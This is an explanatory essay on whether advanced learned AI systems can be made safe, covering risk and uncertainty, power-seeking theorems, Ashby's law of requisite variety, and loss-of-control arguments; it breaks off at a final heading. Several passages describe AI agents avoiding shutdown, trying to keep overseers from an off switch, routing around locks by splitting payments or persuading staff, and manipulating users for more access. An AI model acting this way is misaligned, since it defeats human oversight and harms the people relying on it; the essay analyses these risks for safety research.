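# Can advanced learned AI systems be made safe? The impossibility argument and the view of capability as freedom of action

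## What it would mean for a learned system to be safe, or for safety to be impossible

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most work in the field assumes that this can be done, but a smaller group of researchers doubts that it can be done for advanced systems. A system's capability is what it can bring about when it tries, given the means it has. The researchers' general argument is that every gain in capability gives a system more ways to act, that some of those ways do harm, and that at some point there are too many for anyone to specify, check or control. No single author has set out the whole argument, so any full version is a reconstruction from several writers, who use the words "safe" and "impossible" in quite different ways.

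### Learning in place of rules

The dispute concerns learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. By contrast, a programmer could write a spam filter as a list of rules, such as blocking every message from an unknown sender that mentions a lottery prize. If the filter then blocks a message from the real state lottery, the programmer can find that rule and change it.

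To build a learned filter, developers instead collect many messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and feed them to a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the network classifies a message wrongly, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these adjustments, the filter works, often better than the list of rules did, but it contains no written rule about lotteries.

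The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes today's general-purpose AI models in the same terms. They learn tasks from data, using features that are learned during training and not coded by anyone. Developers choose the data, the network's architecture and the training objective, and training then produces the behaviour. To find out what that behaviour is, developers have to watch the system at work or study its weights, whose workings the report calls poorly understood.

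### Harm, risk and uncertainty

Engineers developed ways of thinking about safety long before the debate over AI. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and found that important aspects of them are easier to understand when risk is distinguished from uncertainty. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applied that approach to learned systems, using three definitions.

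A harm is an unwanted outcome that causes a loss above some threshold of severity. A missed tumour is well above the threshold, while a poor film recommendation is below it. Risk is the expected loss from what a system does, calculated by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding the results. This meaning entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists at least four other technical meanings. If an AI agent that handles payments misdirects one transfer in 10,000, and each mistake costs $50,000, the risk is $5 per transfer. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remedy. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, so the expected loss can't be calculated. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) contrasts a roulette bet, where the odds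 are known, with a choice between two dinner parties. On this account, making a system safer means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harm.

Ordinary training reduces only the risk, and does so imperfectly. Suppose a learned system applies a function h to an input X, and the right answer is Y. A loss function L measures how far h(X) is from Y. Developers would like to minimise the risk R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], the average loss over everything the system will meet, but they do not know the distribution of X and Y, so they minimise the average loss over the examples they have. Varshney and Alemzadeh list several ways this can fail to make a system safe. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system meets in use. Or they may come from the right distribution but include nothing from large regions of it, because cases there are rare; in those regions the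 system's behaviour depends on the assumptions built into its design rather than on data. Even a system with the lowest possible risk meets only a finite number of real cases, so its actual losses can be much worse than the average. The loss function also usually measures error rather than harm, so it can assign a small loss to a deadly error.

Uncertainty matters most where the estimated risk is tiny. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. Similarly, a low estimate of a learned system's risk is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it.

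### Four grades of "safe"

In the strictest sense, a safe system never does harm, whatever happens. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the best-known defender of the view that advanced AI is uncontrollable, gives a tic-tac-toe program as an example of such a system. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) notes that one can verify such a program at the level of its source code. The game has few positions, and the program can only mark a square.

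A system is proved safe when someone has written a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do, and has shown by proof or exhaustive check that the system meets it. Whether a system is proved safe depends on what people know, so a system may be harmless although nobody can prove it. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. A delivery robot with a proven speed limit may still park in front of a fire exit if the specification doesn't mention fire exits.

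Most engineering uses a looser standard, under which a product is safe if it does harm less often than some stated rate. Societies set different rates for different products. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft. For AI models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

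The loosest grade of safety is safe enough to be worth using, which depends on the benefits and on the alternatives. This bar can be very low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it carried out a task large enough to stop anyone else from building a worse one. He sets the bar there because he regards the alternative as near-certain extinction. Someone who thinks the alternative is a few more years without AGI would set it far higher.

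### Four senses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" covers at least as much ground.

- A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself.
- A thing may be impossible by any general algorithm. No single procedure then gives the right answer for every possible system. A theorem of this kind is a worst-case result, and it leaves open that some method works on the systems people actually build.
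- A thing may be impossible with obtainable data, because the method that would work calls for more examples or more tests than anyone can collect.
- A thing may be impossible in the time available, although a later generation could do it.

It is logically possible to guarantee that an AI agent will never delete its user's files, but computability theory rules out a procedure that settles the question for every program. An engineer can still settle it in minutes for a particular agent that runs on a machine with read-only access, by checking the permissions. If the agent needs to write files and testing is the only source of evidence, developers can at best show that deletions are rare. Showing that they happen less than once in a billion tasks would take billions of trials, which the developers may be unable to run, and if the release is next Friday, they may not have time for even a million.

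In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky observes that people say "impossible" both when they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms and when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". The second use describes the speaker's own knowledge and fits none of the four senses above, though it may be good evidence of difficulty if the speaker has looked hard for a way.

### The freedom argument

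The general case against the safety of advanced learned systems has five premises and a conclusion. In this argument, "freedom" means freedom of action, the range of outcomes that an agent can reach from its current situation.

1. Greater capability means that a system can reach more outcomes.
2. Some of these outcomes are harmful, and the worst of them get worse as capability grows.
3. Safety requires a constraint on every harmful freedom, that is, on every way in which the system could bring about harm.
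4. Training and checking always leave some harmful freedoms unconstrained.
5. The greater the possible harm, the lower the failure rate that people can tolerate.

Therefore, past some level of capability, no method of making the system safe is good enough.

Few people in the field would dispute the first two premises as rough statements. Yudkowsky writes that a more intelligent system has new external options, and probably even more new internal ones. He adds that useful abilities spread to unwanted uses, since an algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that models that can write working code can also help write malware. Stating premise 1 precisely requires a way to measure freedom of action, and it is not obvious how to do that. Both premises also concern only what a system could do, which does not by itself determine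 how dangerous the system is. A surgeon, for example, is not more dangerous than a bus driver just because the surgeon knows more ways to kill.

Premise 3 has support from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a law by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby suggesting that a controller must have at least as much expressivity as the system it controls. Loosely, the controller needs a response for each thing the system might do. If so, a human overseer falls behind as the system becomes able to do more. But we can also satisfy Ashby's law by reducing what the system can do. The read-only permission in the earlier example blocks every method of deleting a file, including methods nobody has thought of. So premise 3 is right that every harmful freedom needs a constraint, but a single constraint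 can cover many of them.

The evidence for premise 4 starts with the fact that training is finite. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that when a system has a very large space of outcomes, such as a self-driving car, training samples cannot give even mild coverage of it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the same point about language models, which have to generalise from a finite stock of human preferences, examples or written principles to situations that never came up in training. Yudkowsky adds that developers cannot train a dangerous system by letting it do something lethal and then correcting it, so any good behaviour they instil under safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. These arguments show that training offers no guarantee, but experiments have to settle how often the unconstrained cases turn up and how bad they are.

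Premise 5 can be expressed arithmetically. If people will accept an expected loss of at most B per year from some system, and its worst failure causes a loss of H, then the tolerable rate of that failure is B/H per year. If the worst failure grows from ten deaths to ten thousand, the tolerable rate falls by a factor of a thousand. Wide use tightens the requirement on each action, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion. Großmann warns that failures can also multiply when a system copies itself or when competition rewards those who cut corners. Still, B/H reaches zero only if H is infinite. Yampolskiy in effect takes that step when he writes that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Premise 4 completes the argument by itself only if the tolerable rate is exactly zero, rather than very small, because any remaining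 risk is then too much.

This exposes a gap in the reconstruction. Premise 4 implies that the failure rate developers achieve stays above zero, and premise 5 implies that the rate people can tolerate keeps falling. Together they don't imply that the achieved rate will ever permanently exceed the tolerable one. Suppose that with each generation of systems the tolerable rate halves, while better methods cut the achieved rate to a third. The achieved rate then eventually drops below the tolerable one and stays there, however high it started. If instead the achieved rate halves and the tolerable rate falls to a third, the pessimists are right. The conclusion therefore needs a sixth assumption, that methods of control improve more slowly than the stakes rise.

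*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the race between AI capability and control as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is what developers, governments and institutions can do to understand, constrain and interrupt them. It cautions that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. The sixth assumption is therefore a forecast, though I would state it more strongly if such scales existed.

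### Who holds what

Yampolskiy comes closest to defending the whole argument. He defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and concludes that it has no solution, because AI can be made safer but never completely safe. He illustrates the kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under "aligned" control, it guesses what the passenger wants and finds a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement offers both control and safety, since people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and people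 who hand it over no longer have it. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises perfect safety, but many people would accept aligned control even if it were imperfect.

His conclusion is also narrower than its wording suggests. He analyses only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases to future work. He chose the worst case because he thinks technology will eventually force people to face it, and that they will get only one chance at it.

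*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to break down arguments about AI risk from a long-running interview podcast. Its outline of Yampolskiy's case has a different emphasis. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine", as hopeless as perpetual motion, since it would amount to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The comparison is too strong, because physical law forbids perpetual motion, whereas the case against bug-free software rests on the record of past software. The paper also compares his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable. It finds that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and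 whether people can recover from failures.

Yudkowsky uses "impossible" in a different sense from Yampolskiy, with whom he is often grouped, and "safe" in a much weaker one. He writes that nothing in *AGI Ruin* is about impossibility in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (An aligned system is one whose aims or behaviour match what its developers or users intend.) He denies that anyone will find those ideas in time and get them right on the first try at which a mistake is fatal. A hundred years of work combined with unlimited retries would change his answer, but he writes that either one alone would still leave a challenge that threatens humanity.

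Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to the idea of a finished solution to alignment. He argues that people disagree about values and change them, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves, so there is no fixed target to align a system with. Even if someone fixes a target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it across open-ended use. Well-aligned systems can also do harm together, just as drivers who each obey the law can produce a traffic jam. Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified problems can have solutions under restricted conditions, and that his theoretical evidence consists of worst-case results. He also agrees that approximate alignment is enough for many uses, but answers that rare failures add up at scale. He recommends continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions. One could accept nearly all of this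 and still think that continual work can keep advanced AI acceptably safe.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI developer Anthropic says the difficulty of building safe advanced systems could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible" and sketches three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "essentially unsolvable" as an empirical fact, and the right course is not to develop very advanced AI at all. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, in which case good results from today's models cannot rule out the pessimistic scenario.

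### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy also writes that it is standard practice in computer science to show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before investing resources in it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. In *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, he puts the burden of proof on those who say the problem is solvable.

This is doubtful as an account of how research works. People usually find out whether a hard problem has a solution by working on it, and often the first proof that something is possible is a working example. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives the example of heavier-than-air flight. People who called it impossible were making a claim about every approach that anyone would ever think of, and a single aircraft refuted that claim. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says that early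 failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they yield a proof of impossibility.

Both sides bear the burden of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the burden in science falls on the adherents of any hypothesis proposed for acceptance, which includes both "AI control is solvable" and "AI control is unsolvable". Yampolskiy himself reports that earlier writers in both camps offered little proof or rigour. If neither side has a proof, we don't know whether the problem is solvable.

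Decisions about whether to use a technology follow other rules. The encyclopedia's example is an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Delaying a flight when the engine is sound is a smaller mistake than taking off with a faulty one, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to keep the aircraft on the ground. The Nautilus article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* applies the burden of proof to this kind of decision through the precautionary principle, which calls for positive proof of safety before anyone deploys a new technology. In that form the demand is reasonable, whether or not the control problem has a solution. A developer who wants to release a powerful system should have to show that it is safe.

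The remaining disagreement is about which grade of safety the developer has to show. The Nautilus article holds that having only probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. No airliner has ever offered more than that, and passengers board because there is evidence that fatal failures are very rare.

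## Capability as freedom of action

The freedom argument begins with the claim that a more capable system can reach more outcomes. Researchers have proposed two measures, empowerment and power, that help to test this claim. Both can be calculated exactly in small artificial worlds, and they partly support the argument's first two premises, though neither measures how dangerous a system is. The third premise, that every harmful freedom needs a constraint, draws on Ashby's law, but something as simple as a lock can violate the condition under which that law applies.

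### Three meanings of "degrees of freedom"

The argument can be put as the claim that advanced AI has too many degrees of freedom to control. "Degrees of freedom" has three technical meanings, and only one of them fits here.

In mechanics, a degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move. A loose brick has six, since it can slide along three axes and turn about three, while a door on its hinges has one. In statistics, a model's degrees of freedom are the quantities that can vary independently, which for a neural network are roughly its weights. In the study of agents, the phrase refers to options, as when *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses "degrees of freedom (or options)" for what an organism or robot could do from its current situation.

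A system can have many degrees of freedom in one of these senses and few in another. A spam filter may have a hundred million weights, but it can only mark a message as spam or let it through. A door has only one mechanical degree of freedom, but opening it can let a tiger out of its cage. So a network with a trillion weights does not necessarily have a trillion ways to act or to do harm. The number of weights is relevant to whether training produces the behaviour that developers want, which is a separate problem. The first three premises of the freedom argument concern the outcomes that an agent can reach.

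The mechanical sense also makes premise 3 look stronger than it is. To hold a brick still, an engineer has to block all six motions, because blocking five still leaves the brick free to move in the sixth. The outcomes of actions are rarely independent in this way. If a robot can reach fifty rooms only through one door, locking that door removes all fifty outcomes.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can reach

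The measure Salge and colleagues describe comes from an earlier paper, also called *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005). In the board game Othello, one of their examples, strategy improved once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them. But the number of moves is a poor guide to how much an agent controls, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measure how much difference the agent's choices can make to what it later observes.

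They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by carrying out a sequence of n actions, and receives a message by reading its sensors afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. If an agent has two buttons that each light a different lamp, its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. This falls to about half a bit if one press in nine lights the wrong lamp, and to zero if the lamps light at random.

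In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. Five steps allow 5^5 = 3,125 sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. On an open grid, the robot can reach 61 cells within five steps, which gives 5.9 bits. In a long corridor, it can reach only its own cell and five on each side, so 11 cells, or 3.5 bits. Salge and colleagues report the same calculation for a 10-by-10 maze, where the values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 cells.

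The result depends on how far ahead one looks. Given 100 steps, the robot in the maze could get from any cell to any other, so every position would have the same empowerment. The result also depends on what the robot can sense. In another experiment, researchers put a pushable box on the grid. Standing near the box increased the robot's empowerment only if the robot could perceive where the box was, because otherwise pushing it did not change what the robot observed.

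Empowerment counts only the effects a system can sense, which is a problem if we use it to measure danger. If a delivery robot knocks over paint cans behind it, where it has no camera, it has no empowerment over the paint, even though someone has to clean up the spill. To measure what a system can do to people, we would have to count the states that people can tell apart and care about, whether or not the system can sense them.

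Even that count would leave out which outcomes are harmful. Suppose a wall separates the robot on the open grid from one more cell, which holds a switch that floods the building. Removing the wall raises the number of reachable cells only from 61 to 62, and empowerment from 5.93 to 5.95 bits. A robot in a corridor with the switch at one end is more dangerous than a robot on an open grid without a switch, though it has far less freedom. Premise 2, that some of the outcomes are harmful, therefore needs a list of harms and how bad each one is, separate from the measure.

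Empowerment also describes an agent's situation, not its skill. A professional hacker and a toddler given the same keyboard can each press any sequence of a thousand keys, including one that spells out a working cyberattack. If they have the same view of the screen, they have the same empowerment. For premise 1, we need to count only the outcomes that a system would bring about if it aimed at them, which would include the cyberattack for the hacker but not for the toddler. In this form, the premise holds for most general improvements in AI, because a model that gets better at planning or programming can deliberately reach results that it could previously have reached only by luck. It doesn't hold for every improvement, since a more accurate tumour detector still has only two outputs.

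### Power over a range of goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead of a count of states. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives each state a number, which represents how much a particular goal favours it. Their measure is

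POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where s is the agent's current state and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that a perfect agent could collect from s if its goal were R, and E averages over many possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting position, which the agent didn't choose, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

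Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3. An agent that can move immediately to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. So the average benefit of extra options soon levels off.

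The same toy world gives some support to premise 2. The expected reward of the worst state within reach is 1/(n + 1), which falls from 0.5 for one state to 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. More generally, adding outcomes to a list can't improve the worst one. But the agent would get this reward if it aimed for the worst state, and a perfect agent in this world goes to the state its own goal ranks highest. People might rank the states differently.

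The main theorem is about what perfect agents tend to do. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, "off", A or B, and its goal assigns them the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so a perfect agent avoids being off in the other four. With 99 alternatives to "off", it would avoid being off in 99 percent of the orders. The agent doesn't need to fear death for this to happen, because "off" is only one of the many states it could settle in.

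Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Suppose one set of long-run behaviours contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that favours the larger set. So among the rearrangements of any reward function for which one set is strictly better than the other, the larger set is better in at least half. They apply a corollary to a Pac-Man position where going left means immediate death. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, a perfect player stays alive, even though most of these assignments look nothing like the normal score.

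This is a real result about incentives, but it assumes that the agent acts perfectly in a finite world that it observes completely. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to imperfect agents, but they don't prove it. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. If a company strongly rewards a cleaning robot for switching itself off at six o'clock, the robot's goal is one of the minority for which "off" is best. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that such goals may be hard to specify. They also say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense take it from others. The theorem gives a reason to worry about an effective agent whose goal nobody chose carefully, but it does not show that trained models are such agents.

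### Ability, affordance, autonomy and inclination

How dangerous an AI system is depends on at least four things that people can conflate when they use the word "capability". For an AI agent that pays a company's invoices, ability is its skill at tasks such as reading a contract or working out how to forge one. Its affordances are the means of action the company gives it, such as a bank account. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person's approval. Its inclination is what it tends to do with the options it has. An agent could be very good at forgery, have access to the account and work unsupervised, and still pay every invoice correctly for years.

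In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a system's intrinsic capabilities and propensities from extrinsic factors, which are its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions to use those affordances. In the invoice example, the bank account is an affordance, and the right to send up to $500 without asking is a permission. Stix and colleagues concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers understand too little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to a loss of control.

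Other writers define capability differently, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define capabilities as the actions that a system can carry out by itself with the tools it has, such as running code or making payments. They write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier". That is plausible under their definition, which includes access to things like a bank account, but it would be much less plausible as a claim about skill alone.

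In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of agent. At the first, a language model produces text that has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a developer wrote. At the third it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to take another step. At the fifth it writes and runs new code. After reviewing the benefits and risks, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They would accept agents that leave people some control but oppose fully autonomous ones, because an agent that can write and run any code may be able to override human control.

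The levels describe who decides, but not what is at stake. A program at the second level might choose which of two patients gets a ventilator, while an agent at the highest level might write code on an isolated machine with no network connection. Mitchell and colleagues are right that the highest level is special, because code can create new affordances. For example, an agent that can write a program to send email doesn't need anyone to give it an email tool. But the program can send email only if someone has connected the machine it runs on to a network.

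*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly rejects inferring greater danger from greater capability. For disasters in which an AI system acts by itself, the paper considers capability together with autonomy, external access and persistence. It also warns against multiplying such factors in one universal formula, because their importance varies from case to case. For instance, people can do severe harm with a system that has almost no autonomy, but multiplying the factors would rate that system as nearly safe.

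### Three hard cases

A chess engine that no human can beat is extraordinarily good at one task. It also has a great deal of freedom if we simply count options, because the first five moves by each side can be played in about 69 trillion ways. The opponent chooses half of those moves, but the engine still has far more options than a robot that can only flip a switch to open a dam. None of the engine's options hurts anyone. Making the engine stronger changes which games it wins but adds no harmful outcome, so for this system premise 1 is true in a sense and premise 2 is false.

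A strong model that can only answer questions is a harder case, because its readers can act for it. If it may reply only yes or no, twenty replies can form about a million different sequences. If it can write freely, its answers might include instructions for making a poison. The model has almost no affordances of its own, but it has some influence over how readers use theirs. Greater ability increases this influence even if the model can still only write text, since better answers are more useful to a malicious reader and better arguments are more persuasive. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances and permissions, which is the case that fits the freedom argument best.

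A weak agent with wide permissions can do great harm. Suppose a company gives a clumsy agent full control of its customer database and asks it to remove duplicate entries. The agent mishandles apostrophes and deletes everyone called O'Brien or O'Neill. A more able agent with the same permissions would be less likely to make this mistake, so here more capability makes the system safer. It would also be better at stealing the database, if it were inclined to. Whether extra ability reduces accidents by more than it increases deliberate harm depends on the agent's inclination and on who is using it, and we can't learn either from a count of reachable outcomes.

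### What a controller has to match

The main theoretical support for premise 3 is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances it faces. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the law with a heating system, which can't keep a room warm if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat reads the temperature once a year. They also point out that only the responses a regulator will actually use count, so an emergency stop that every operator is too frightened to press adds nothing to control.

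*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the law in logarithmic form. The variety of a system is the logarithm of the number of states that we can distinguish in it. If the regulator has less variety than the system it regulates, some of the variety remains in the outcome:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

To see why, suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. Each result can then come from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so the D disturbances must lead to at least D/R different results. The logarithm of the number of different results is therefore at least log D − log R.

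For example, suppose an AI agent can go wrong in 1,024 ways (10 bits) and its overseer has 16 remedies (4 bits). However the overseer uses them, at least 64 different results (6 bits) remain possible, and at most one of these is the result the overseer wants. Doubling the number of remedies lowers this minimum by only one bit. If the next version of the agent can go wrong in twice as many ways, the overseer needs twice as many remedies to keep the minimum from rising.

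This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to have people supervise AI agents by reviewing what they do. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents in businesses, cites an argument from Ashby's law that a one-off audit can't be the only check on a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. It also reports that practitioners see human review breaking down at the speed and scale of agents' work. These practitioners propose that machines handle the variety while people set the boundaries and remain accountable for the consequences.

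But the calculation assumed that no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, and many safeguards are useful because they give the same result for many disturbances. Switching the agent off turns all 1,024 faults into one result, an idle agent. If a response can give the same result for up to k disturbances, the smallest possible number of results is D/(kR) instead of D/R. For an off switch that always works, k equals D, so the law no longer sets any limit. A lock, such as a read-only permission or a payment system that refuses every transfer above $500, works the same way.

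Locks and off switches also have weaknesses. An overseer who switches an agent off too readily loses the benefits of its work. An agent that resembles the perfect agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem may try to stop anyone from reaching the switch. And a lock stops only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can't send more than $500 at a time might send $500 a thousand times, or persuade an accountant to make the payment. A more capable system is more likely to find such a route, which is the part of premise 3 that remains true. The overseer still has to establish that every route to the harm passes through the lock. This can be difficult, but it is often a much smaller task than listing every harmful action.

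### Machinery that maintains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen have a more ambitious argument, which, if correct, means that locks would fail too. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, states the strongest form of the conclusion, that no external method can keep AGI aligned in the long term and that any attempt to build or use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life. Ellen develops the argument in *The Control Problem*.

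Ellen's argument is about "self-sufficient learning machinery", which is how he defines AGI. This machinery learns across many domains and produces and maintains its own parts without human help. An economy that automated all of its mines, factories and repair shops would qualify, but no existing model does.

To stay safe, such machinery would have to control its own effects on the world. Ellen describes control as a loop with five steps. The controller detects what is happening, models the environment, simulates the effects of possible actions, compares them with what human safety requires, and corrects them. Every step has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, small errors in a simulation can grow until the prediction is useless, and corrections arrive late. Ellen holds that every alignment method must use such a loop and therefore has these limits. He concludes that nobody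 can soundly guarantee that the long-run probability of human extinction stays below any reasonable bound.

The next step is what Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence. The machinery keeps producing new parts to replace worn ones, and it keeps learning new code. Some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help parts of the same kind survive and multiply, and these become more common over time. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require the machinery to plan or want anything. Hardware also benefits from conditions that people can't survive. For instance, making chips requires extreme heat, while a human body has to stay near room temperature throughout its life. Selection acts on every physical effect of the parts, but the control loop tracks only a tiny fraction of these effects. Ellen therefore argues that the environment gradually moves towards what the machinery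 needs and out of the range in which people can live.

The argument draws attention to how a population of machines could change in ways that none of them intended, which most discussions of an AI system's goals leave out. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, but its author reports becoming less sceptical after studying it further. The argument is not a proof, though. Its central step has a gap, and Ellen says that his essay contains no formal reasoning.

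Tracking the effects that matter is different from tracking every effect. A living room contains about a billion billion billion molecules of air, and a thermostat tracks none of them. It measures only the temperature and can only switch on or off, which is enough because the people in the room care about the temperature, not the position of each molecule. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that the goal determines what a controller needs to sense. Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and says the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but he does not estimate either amount. We learn little from the fact that a controller misses most physical effects until we know how many of the missed effects could kill people, and how quickly.

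A related theorem, by Roger Conant and Ashby, holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Ellen lists it among the possible limits on control, since no machine could contain a model of the whole world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares it with a more precise result from control theory, the internal model principle. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. This requirement covers only that class. To cancel the steady hum of a power line, for example, a controller needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency, but not a model of the power station.

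Ellen could answer that nobody knows in advance which effects matter. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930, but chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases threatened the ozone layer. No lock or monitor would have caught a harm that nobody had thought of. But governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, while the damage was still reversible. They had time because the harm built up slowly and because people controlled the factories. Fully self-sufficient machinery would remove that control, and its harm might build up faster.

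Selection may also be weaker than the argument requires. It depends on copies that differ from one another and pass on their differences. Machinery that checks every copy against an approved design would reduce those differences, as long as the checking kept working. Learning would add to them, because a system that keeps learning changes after it has passed its checks. Which effect would be larger over centuries is an open question, so the argument falls well short of establishing "certain extinction".

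Finally, both Ashby's law and Landry and Ellen's argument treat the system being controlled as fixed. A heating engineer has to accept the weather, but AI developers decide what kind of system they build. They can keep it dependent on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and give it few affordances. Chin and colleagues add that control can be indirect. A delivery company sets rules and pays bonuses that make most unwanted journeys unattractive to its drivers, without steering their trucks. In the same way, people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling everything an AI system does.

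Ellen would agree that there is a choice, since he concludes that nobody should come anywhere near building such machinery. Whether developers will be willing to make that choice is a harder question. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems in more critical settings, with broader affordances and permissions. They think that unless societies manage this pressure, AI systems will probably end up with enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with bad aims or an ordinary malfunction.

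## Whether safe behaviour is too rare for training to find

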